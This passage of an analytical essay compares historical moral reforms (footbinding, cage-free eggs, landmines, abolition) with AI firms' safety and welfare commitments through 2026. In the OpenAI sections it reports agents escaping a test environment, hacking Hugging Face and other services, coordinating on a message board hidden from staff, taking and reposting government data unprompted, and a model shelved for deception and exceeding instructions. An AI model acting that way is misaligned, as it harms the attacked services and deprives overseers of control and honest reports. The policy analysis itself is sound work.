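The anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates, in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), think the marriage story is mostly wrong for the villages, where the great majority of Chinese people lived. They interviewed 1,800 elderly women in northern and south-western China about their childhoods. Many families had depended on selling thread, cloth and other goods that girls made by hand, and binding a girl's feet kept her sitting at this work. Bossen told the Harvard Gazette, in *Unraveling a brutal custom* (2011), that she had always wondered how poor farmers could manage without women's labour, and her answer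 is that women and girls with bound feet still worked. CNN (2017) reports that girls as young as seven were spinning and weaving. When factories began to sell cheap yarn and cloth, the girls' handwork lost its value, and their mothers no longer needed to keep them sitting still.

Bossen and Gates tested this by pooling the village data and estimating how a girl's work affected the odds that her feet were bound. Girls who did handwork for income were significantly more likely to have bound feet than other girls, and the practice declined earlier where girls did no commercial handwork. They also drew on Gates's earlier survey of nearly 5,000 women in Sichuan. *Feet and Fabrication*, an earlier study they both worked on, also found that changes in textile production had undercut footbinding in two counties of Shaanxi province.

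The survey evidence is much better than anything we have on how many villagers took a pledge, but it can't settle why footbinding ended. Factory cloth travelled along the same railways and roads as schoolteachers, reformers and government inspectors, so villages that lost their handwork early may also have heard the arguments early. Girls in Europe and India also spun thread without having their feet bound, so handwork alone does not explain why the custom existed. The finding that bound women did not marry above their class is also weaker evidence against Mackie than it appears. In his account, binding only keeps a girl from being passed over for marriage, so where almost everyone binds, it gives her no advantage over other girls.

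One woman's memory in Bossen and Gates's book supports both explanations. When she was seven, her mother bound her feet in a buckwheat field and told her that they were too big and no family would want her. Then her mother made her walk home, sit down and spin. Mothers may well have given the usual reason while also needing the thread. The loss of handwork probably explains when village families became willing to stop, and Mackie's mechanism explains why they stopped so quickly and did not start again.

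### Caged hens

Footbinding and most child labour ended after the work had lost its value. Cages for laying hens are still cheaper than the alternatives, so the campaign against them tests whether organised pressure can change a reluctant industry. Campaigners mainly try to persuade or embarrass large food companies into promising to buy only cage-free eggs by a certain date. Bollard and Buckland (2025), in *Crunch time for cage-free*, count more than 2,700 companies that have made such pledges. The most common deadline was 2025.

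Advocacy seems to have produced the pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence published in March 2026, cites research by Founders Pledge showing that companies often announced their pledges just after a campaign had targeted them, and that announcements largely stopped when campaigns paused. Consumer demand mattered less. In one American study, 55 per cent of consumers would pay nothing extra for cage-free eggs.

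Companies have kept many of the promises. By February 2026, they had fulfilled 64 per cent of pledges due worldwide by the end of 2025, compared with 93 per cent of those due in 2024. A study of 44 countries over 13 years linked each new pledge to an increase of 0.035 percentage points in the share of hens kept without cages, after allowing for the effect of laws. USDA (2026) estimated that the United States had 148.8 million cage-free hens at the start of July. The department's *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) counts about 312 million hens laying eggs for eating, so roughly 48 per cent of the flock was cage-free. A decade earlier the share was between 6 and 13 per cent, depending on the source.

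The share of pledges kept overstates progress, because it counts a small restaurant chain and a national supermarket equally. Supermarkets sell more than half of American eggs, and Vox's *The real reason all of your eggs still aren't cage-free* (2026) identifies them as the main laggards. Kroger cut its promise in 2022 from all its eggs by 2025 to 70 per cent by 2030, according to Greene (2026), in *Outrage Grows in Chicago and Atlanta as Kroger Faces Backlash*. Ahold Delhaize, which owns Food Lion and Stop & Shop, moved its deadline from 2025 to 2032. After a year of protests and television advertisements, it agreed in March 2026 to publish targets every two years but kept the later date. Among food manufacturers, Hershey and Campbell's have fulfilled their pledges, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods have removed theirs, according to a Humane League release reproduced by Ohlemeier (2026)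 in *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*.

Companies blame weak demand, bird flu and high prices. Bollard and Buckland, who work for a foundation that funds these campaigns, answer that a dozen cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents more to produce. In Chicago, Target charged $1.70 more for them than for its cheapest caged eggs. In Michigan, where selling caged eggs is illegal, its cage-free eggs were the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. Shelf prices are an imperfect guide to costs, since a shop can make up a loss on eggs through other products. But the comparison suggests that much of the premium is a markup on customers who care about how hens are kept, and that it disappears when every shop has to sell cage-free eggs.

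Bird flu tested the norm by killing tens of millions of hens and sending egg prices to record levels. Some companies used the outbreak as a reason to abandon their promises. Arizona postponed its ban on caged eggs by seven years, and Nevada suspended its own for 120 days. Yet the number of cage-free hens grew by 16 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Agri-Pulse's *Egg prices avoid past spikes with fewer HPAI cases* (2026). Farmers who have rebuilt their barns have little reason to put the cages back, and about ten states require cage-free eggs.

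Where campaigners are weaker and no law applies, the same companies behave differently. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2 per cent of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, and none of those in Greater China did. Unilever has reached 100 per cent in Europe and North America but had reached only 7 per cent in Asia and Oceania by 2023, and now says it will drop its global goal. *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, takes these figures from the companies' own reports. A company that believed cages were wrong would presumably object to them in China too, though cage-free eggs are also harder to buy there. In Europe, the law may soon matter more than pledges. Harvey's *EU pushes ahead with plan to ban caged hen egg farming* (2026) reported in November that the EU plans to ban cages for laying hens.

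A second campaign by many of the same groups has largely failed so far. The Better Chicken Commitment, which began in 2016, asks companies to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat. By February 2026 companies had fulfilled 6 per cent of the commitments due by the end of 2025, and 76 per cent of those with commitments due had not reported any progress. The extra cost of production is not clearly higher than for cage-free eggs, since Faunalytics estimates it at 6 to 22 per cent, against at least 8 to 19 per cent for the eggs. But the commitment has five parts, including a switch to breeds that grow more slowly, eat more feed and reduce what each farm can produce. Few shoppers would recognise a slower-growing breed as easily as the words "cage-free" on a carton. The campaign is also younger than the cage-free one. The Dutch chicken industry has met an even stricter standard with the cooperation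 of the whole supply chain, so failure elsewhere was not inevitable.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines remain in the ground after a war and kill farmers and children for decades. In 1992 six charities founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, led by Jody Williams. Negotiations that gave every state a veto made little progress, so in 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to write a treaty without the others. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty in Ottawa. They promised never to use, make or stockpile the mines, to destroy their stocks within four years and to clear their minefields within ten. More than 160 states eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million mines.

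Most of them gave up fairly little by making this promise. The Cold War had ended, and a 1996 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross, endorsed by a number of senior officers, had argued that the mines were of limited military use. Most states that expected to need mines stayed out. Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The United States refused because it wanted to keep mines in Korea. Finland, which has a land border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, did not join until 2012, the same year Poland ratified.

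Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led some of Russia's neighbours to reconsider the treaty. Russian forces laid huge numbers of mines, which helped to stop Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the treaty. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and their forces needed the freedom to use every available means of defence. In April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said the country faced no immediate threat but had to prepare for a more dangerous neighbourhood. Finnish officials also pointed out that Russia was not bound by the treaty.

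Finland's parliament approved withdrawal from the treaty by 157 votes to 18, and Lithuania's by 107 to none. The treaty requires six months' notice, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by late February 2026. A state at war cannot leave until the war is over, so Ukraine, also a member, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty has no provision for suspension.

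None of the five governments argued that the mines were harmless or that the campaigners had been wrong about civilians. They promised to keep to the rest of the laws of war, and Estonia's foreign minister said the country had no current plans to acquire mines. But going without mines had become riskier. Dafoe's selection argument predicts this kind of reversal, since a rival not bound by the ban was gaining an advantage from using mines and the states nearest to it had the most to lose.

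Norway fits that explanation less well. It also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty and criticised Finland's decision to leave, arguing that each departure makes landmines more acceptable everywhere. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter, at about 200 kilometres, so it gives up less by going without landmines. It had also hosted the final negotiations in 1997 and tied its reputation to the treaty, much as Britain did with its slave-trade patrols.

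The reversal has so far been mostly confined to states near Russia, and well over 150 states remain members. A treaty can survive losing the members for whom it has become a burden, but their restraint mattered most, because a promise not to lay mines changes little for a state that doesn't expect to be invaded.

### What the cases have in common

| Reform | Who benefits | Who pays | Cheap substitute? | Who organised | Has the norm held? |
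|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Everyone, including those who pay | Chemical users; small producers | In sight at signing, on sale later | Scientists, environmental groups, US officials, then DuPont | Yes |
| US child labour laws | Children; adult workers | Employers; families relying on children's wages | Yes, as schooling began to pay | Reform committees, unions | Mostly; some loosening since 2022 |
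| End of footbinding | Girls | Families selling handmade cloth | Factory cloth | Missionaries, Chinese reformers, officials | Yes |
| Cage-free eggs | Hens | Farmers, retailers, shoppers | Partly; production costs somewhat more | Animal charities | Partly; best where law backs it |
| Better Chicken Commitment | Chickens | Farmers, retailers, shoppers | No | Animal charities | No, outside the Netherlands |
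| Landmine treaty | Civilians in war zones | Armies that expect an invasion | Yes for most states in 1997, not for Russia's neighbours after 2022 | Charities, Canada | Partly; five states have left |
| British abolition | Enslaved Africans | Planters, traders, taxpayers, consumers | No | Quakers, evangelicals, Dissenters | Yes |

Cost is a better predictor of whether these norms lasted than of whether people adopted them. Governments restricted CFCs, and companies promised to give up caged eggs, while the old practice was still cheaper. But apart from British abolition, the norms that have held most firmly are those that hardly anyone would now gain much by abandoning. Britain kept to abolition for sixty years while its rivals profited. It could do so because refusing to sell captives left it less rich than it could have been but did not expose it to invasion, whereas giving up landmines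 might expose Estonia.

Reformers can also help bring about a cheap substitute. DuPont resumed its research because it expected a rule, and American farmers built cage-free barns because their customers had promised to buy the eggs. A forecaster would therefore do better to ask whether engineers know roughly how to make a substitute and lack only a buyer. Asking only whether a substitute already existed would have led to too much pessimism about CFCs in 1985.

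### The campaigns that nobody studies

Selection bias is the error of drawing general conclusions from cases we noticed because of how they turned out. Historians write many books about abolition and very few about campaigns that collapsed early. Suppose that nine in ten successful reforms began with a small group of devoted activists, and that nine in ten failed reforms did too. Knowing that a reform began this way would then not help us predict whether it will succeed.

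The two chicken campaigns are useful here because many of the same organisations put the same kind of pressure on the same kind of company and got very different results. The organisations' skill and sincerity can't explain the difference, so the cause must be what they asked for, how long they had been asking, or whether the law helped. Two cases are a small sample, but they are more informative than several victories with nothing to compare them to.

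Which reforms count as successes also depends on the date of the comparison. Anyone who drew up this table in 2020 would have listed the landmine treaty as a clear success. An American writing in 1925 might have said the same of Prohibition, the ban on alcohol that a powerful moral campaign had won in 1919. The country repealed it in 1933, after the Depression had made the loss of liquor taxes much harder to bear. Some norms that look secure now have not yet been tested by circumstances in which keeping them requires a large sacrifice.

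Hindsight also distorts the column on substitutes, making the alternative look as if it had always been affordable when a reform succeeded and the obstacles look insurmountable when it failed. DuPont said in the early 1980s that CFC substitutes could not compete, but ten years later it was selling them. To avoid this distortion, a researcher would have to use cost estimates made before the outcome was known, and none exist for footbinding.

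Lists that record every promise when it is made are a better guide to the odds of success than famous cases, because they include the failures. Such lists show that companies kept about two-thirds of their cage-free pledges by the deadline and about one in seventeen of their commitments on meat chickens. These figures still overstate a campaign's chances, because they leave out the thousands of companies that never made a pledge.

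## AI safety commitments: which were adopted, and why

AI companies' first safety pledges can be scored like the cage-free ones, because every company agreed to the same written promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more had joined about a year later. The commitments included testing models before release, sharing information about dangers, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

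Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and eleven scored zero. Cost may explain the low scores, since good security is expensive and customers can't see it. The scores may also be too low, since a company that guards its weights well has a reason not to publish how.

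The other pledges required little change from the companies, several of which already did much of what they promised. OpenAI (2023) published a progress report that October. ChatGPT had made AI a political subject the previous winter, and the White House could announce a voluntary deal without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The companies somewhat improved their reputation as responsible developers and may have hoped to put off stricter rules.

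At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each promised to publish a framework describing which risks they considered intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risks below that level. Such a promise costs almost nothing until a model reaches the limit, but could then become very expensive. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent.

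The Seoul commitments had no enforcement mechanism. In March 2025 Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published a safety report only weeks later. The British branch of PauseAI organised a letter, signed by sixty parliamentarians, accusing Google of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and it faced no further consequences.

### Promises that companies weakened

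Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous they could be and required stricter precautions at each higher level. Anthropic also promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control. In May 2025, about a week before releasing the first model to which it applied the third level, the company narrowed that level's security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

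The larger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that one developer stopping to build safeguards while others went ahead without them could create "a world that is less safe". Its rivals had already qualified their own commitments in similar ways. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, and Google wrote that one company's security measures lose much of their social value unless others adopt them too.

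Defenders of the British slave trade similarly argued that if British ships left the African coast, foreign ships would take their place. They were largely right, but Britain could use its navy to make other countries stop. An AI company has no such power and can only ask a government to bind its rivals. This makes Anthropic's argument better than the slave traders', although Anthropic also saves money by following it.

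Under Dafoe's selection argument, we would expect a company to withdraw such a promise if it foresees a loss. Anthropic had never publicly paused training under the policy, so it gave up the promise before a pause had caused it a loss.

California has since given these frameworks some legal force. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may still weaken its framework without penalty if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept its older Preparedness Framework for its own rules, some of which go further than the law requires.

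### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework commits the company to slowing development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of danger until it has the right safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

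Other OpenAI models had already broken out of their controlled test environment in July, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and attacked four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the AI agents had cooperated for months beforehand by leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. By 20 July OpenAI had also paused its employees' access to a model built for long tasks, because the model was failing in ways that the company's tests had not covered. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company then wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored limited access.

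OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on products for customers continued.

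OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that the new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, which is an ongoing expense. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation of the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a trivial sum for a company that spends billions of dollars a year on computing. The delay to the largest run probably mattered more, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate what it cost.

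Fear of another accident is the most obvious motive. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its own post listed the incident first among its reasons and said it had halted some work immediately afterwards. Its models had also broken into other companies' computers, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits regardless of what its staff had intended. OpenAI therefore had reason to act both to protect others and to protect itself.

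The Preparedness Framework may have mattered as well. OpenAI had written down in advance what it would do if a model became this dangerous, and it followed through. But the model reached the limit within weeks of the hack, when OpenAI had other strong reasons to slow down, so it is hard to tell whether the written promise made a difference. The same day it announced the pause, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The changes so far look stricter. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases, the detailed evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use, as a goal.

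A second pause followed in September. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents searching for government data found developer keys to a Department of Education system, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being told to.

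In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI says it paused training from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet, although the timing above makes the pause look like a response to bad publicity. If OpenAI's account is right, it stopped training five days before it told the public about the government websites. This suggests that it was more worried about its models than about the headlines, though it may have known the headlines were coming.

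### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, another model in the same line. The company had planned to launch it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex (CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for further directions (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

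Businesses that give an agent access to their files do not want it to exceed its instructions and then lie about what it did, and they might sue if that happened. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra therefore protected OpenAI's product and legal position as well as the public. OpenAI also made the decision three days after disclosing that agents had misbehaved on government websites, when a release would have looked reckless.

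OpenAI lost about a month, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*. A month is a long time in this market, but the company then had a better product to sell. Nearly any careful manufacturer would have done the same, so the episode is weak evidence of moral conviction.

Companies seem more likely to fix safety problems without outside pressure when those problems harm their customers. A customer deceived by a model suffers and complains, but one who gets its help building a weapon may be satisfied. Companies have much less commercial reason to prevent the second kind of harm, so preventing it depends more on laws and moral convictions.

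### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, is the best candidate for an act of conviction. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and no law required it. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reported the delay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), pointed out that the company was making other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to safety work.

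The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was less impressed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's model estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. It is far below six weeks mainly because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so staff can start the training run in January with better methods.

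Lifland expects more from Anthropic's experimental commitment to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. The forecasters estimate that if the company kept this up as AI research became automated, it would delay the full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

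These figures measure safety, and the commercial cost could be larger. Anthropic may have to sell an older model for six weeks longer than planned, even if its research has hardly slowed. But that research will also improve the next product, and for a company with a strong current model, the loss could be fairly small.

Anthropic may also benefit from its responsible practices. Amodei says such practices attract talented people, and he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in adopting it. He calls this process a "Race to the Top". It closely resembles what Brown calls moral capital, and it gives a company a selfish reason to do something that looks unselfish. Amodei is open about this, and his main argument is that such incentives can pull an industry towards safety.

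He also presents the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of the principles he wants Congress to make law. A rule that Anthropic already follows would be a greater burden on its rivals. An executive would support such a law whether he cynically wanted that advantage or sincerely wanted every company to be careful. We could tell these motives apart if Congress considered a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors.

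The commitment is limited. In the same essay, Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation with China. Anthropic can keep competing despite its delay, while a company that believed in stopping would have had to give up far more.

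### What governments demanded

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could force a developer to withdraw a model within days. That month President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

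The withdrawal kept Anthropic's best models off the market for 19 days. It was not a moral commitment by the company, but it changes how we should read the commitments that came later. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration". OpenAI had just seen a competitor's products withdrawn from the market, so it had good reason to inform the administration voluntarily.

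Companies also had trouble finding out what the government wanted. Officials briefed some of them on the framework in early August, but those companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Vague rules can make companies cautious because nobody knows where the limit is, but such rules also make it hard for the public to check whether anyone is enforcing them.

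Government pressure concerned security much more than speed. In September, President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Because he opposed slowing down, federal pressure is unlikely to explain the pauses in training. It better explains why companies restricted who could use their strongest models.

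Antitrust law may have discouraged restraint. The Associated Press reported that on 18 September subscribers to several chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. If the subscribers won, a company could still slow down alone, at a competitive disadvantage, but companies that agreed to slow down together would risk damages. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks for both joint action by the leading companies and government measures that change their incentives. A law that set the pace for every company would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies could obey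 it without making an agreement with one another.

### Polls, bills and election money

Most Americans would like AI to develop more slowly. In a poll published in October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (discussed in Our World in Data, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, 2026).

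Answering a pollster takes even less effort than signing a petition. The Dissenters had influence because they were willing to change their votes, and these polls don't show how many people would do that over AI. But the agreement between the parties meets one condition for what Kaufmann and Pape call a saintly logroll, because voters who worry about AI could still support either party.

The most ambitious bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw both AI far more capable than people and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development, and create a federal department for AI. Congress has not passed it. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill's definitions would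 cover systems people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI is a priority for the next Congress.

States have gone further than Congress. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, lists laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and Massachusetts that the company supports. In September OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one on screening orders for synthetic genes and another on standards for AI auditors. Lehane admits that the company had not endorsed some of them before and attributes the change to the recent jump in AI capabilities. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a stricter California safety bill, which the governor vetoed.

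People in the AI industry have funded both sides of the dispute over safety rules. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were backing Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million. The group favours a single, light national framework over separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety bill. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million, less than a fifth of that starting sum, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. But by September OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory safety rules, so it is difficult to know what the money for Leading the Future was meant to achieve.

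### Whether the AI lobby resembles the West India interest

The AI industry's lobby resembles the West India interest in some ways. A few rich companies could lose a lot from strict rules, and they depend on ministers and legislators who care more about national strength than about the business. Planters' allies warned that France would gain if Britain gave up the slave trade, and the AI companies' allies now make a similar argument about China. Both lobbies have also found mild reforms useful. Canning's resolutions of 1823 left much of the detail to people with West Indian property, and Lehane concedes that the leading AI developers still largely set their own rules.

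AI companies differ from slave owners in several more important ways. Slave owners disagreed about compensation and timing, but hardly any campaigned for a law against slavery, whereas two of the leading AI companies are asking for binding rules and one has paid for a campaign in favour of them. AI executives could be harmed by the danger they create, unlike planters in London. The West India interest was in decline by 1833, while AI companies are still becoming richer and more useful to the government.

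DuPont is a closer match. It fought limits on CFCs until it expected regulation anyway and believed it could make the replacements better than its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic expect regulation, and both have large safety teams that a smaller competitor would struggle to afford. Lehane wants the federal rules to apply only to the few companies with the most capable models, and says they should not entrench those companies. DuPont's support helped produce a treaty that worked, so a selfish motive is no reason to reject the rules, though it is a reason to check whether the companies have written them to be easy for themselves to follow.

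Unlike DuPont, AI companies have no safe substitute for their most powerful models, so a strict rule might leave them with less to sell. Executives who support rules on testing and reporting, which their companies can afford, may still oppose a limit on how capable their models can become.

### Whether the commitments changed practice

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested one company's promises against unpublished evidence. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. In a review published in October, METR tentatively agreed, but it based that judgement mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the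 same methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have guessed. Scores based on what companies disclose, like those from Wang, Huang and colleagues, can therefore be too high for a company whose published documents are better than its practice. They can also be too low for a company that keeps good security secret.

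The review is still evidence that commitments change how companies behave. Anthropic wrote a risk assessment, showed an outside group material it had withheld from the public, and then received a harsh published verdict. Companies did not do this in 2023. The commitments have made it easier to find out how safe the models are, but METR's findings give little reason to think that they had made the models much safer by the summer of 2026.

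### Which view fits each episode

| Episode | Cost to the developer | Who gains | What pushed it | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, 2023 | Low, except for security | Public; companies' reputations | White House | Political opening |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Low until a model reaches a limit | Public | Governments at the summit | Political opening |
| Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause, February 2026 | None; it avoids a cost | Anthropic; the public only if its argument is right | Competition | Economic |
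| Anthropic's models withdrawn, June 2026 | 19 days without its two best models | Officials worried about security | Commerce Department | Political, by compulsion |
| OpenAI's pauses, July to September 2026 | Weeks of training; lasting monitoring costs | OpenAI; firms its models might attack; public | Accidents; its own framework | Mostly self-protection |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved, September 2026 | About a month's delay | Customers; OpenAI | Internal tests | Economic |
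| OpenAI backs more state bills, September 2026 | Moderate compliance costs | Public; perhaps large developers | New capabilities; expected regulation | Economic and political |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | At least six weeks before the next training run | Public; Anthropic's reputation | Its own leaders | Moral, with reservations |

OpenAI's pauses are the hardest to explain. It stopped some of its work immediately after the hack, before lawmakers had time to demand anything. The pauses followed scandals, as the political view predicts, but a scandal normally works by making outsiders demand something. None of the three views of abolition explains much about people who change their behaviour because they have frightened themselves. Members of Parliament who voted against the slave trade had little comparable experience, although planters who lived through a revolt did.

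Anthropic's delay doesn't fully pass the test for the moral view either. That test requires an expensive commitment soon after a campaign, with no scandal, election or fall in cost to explain it. Leading safety experts did publish a letter calling for coordinated pacing, but they wrote it because of the Hugging Face hack, and a national election took place before Amodei announced the delay. It is also unclear how expensive the delay was. If Anthropic waits again before its next model, while its rivals train theirs and take its customers, the case that it acts from conviction will be much stronger.

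## AI welfare commitments: which were adopted, and who opposes them

When OpenAI paused its training runs, it was protecting itself as well as the public. A welfare commitment doesn't protect a company in this way, because its staff would not share whatever a model might suffer. A welfare commitment that required a large sacrifice would therefore be unusually good evidence that moral concern can change what AI companies do, but nearly all those on record by early December 2026 require only a small one.

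### Anthropic's measures

The best-documented examples come from Anthropic. In August 2025 it let two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, end conversations in its consumer chat service. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) reports that, in tests before its release, Claude Opus 4 showed a strong preference against harmful tasks and "a pattern of apparent distress" with users who sought harmful content. The models may end a chat when repeated attempts to redirect the user have failed or when the user asks them to, but not when someone may be at imminent risk. The user can immediately start a new chat, or edit an earlier message and continue from there. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes its reporter's unsuccessful attempt to make a model end a chat.

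Anthropic described the feature as one of its "low-cost interventions" and expected the vast majority of users never to notice it. The feature also has a commercial use, since a company gains little from serving a customer who keeps asking for help with terrorism. In early 2023, Microsoft had its Bing chatbot end conversations to stop it from behaving erratically, and did not present this as a welfare measure.

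In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values it wants its models to have and which it uses to train them. It says Anthropic is "not sure whether Claude is a moral patient" but considers the issue "live enough to warrant caution". Admitting this doubt in public took some courage, but it didn't commit the company to any particular action. Anyone may copy the document without permission, so a rival could adopt the same position for free.

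Anthropic has also changed how it retires old models. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released for as long as the company exists. After retiring Claude Opus 3, it held a "retirement interview" in February 2026 to ask about the model's preferences. The model's answer was that it would like to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a blog. Storing the weights and running the blog cost the company almost nothing.

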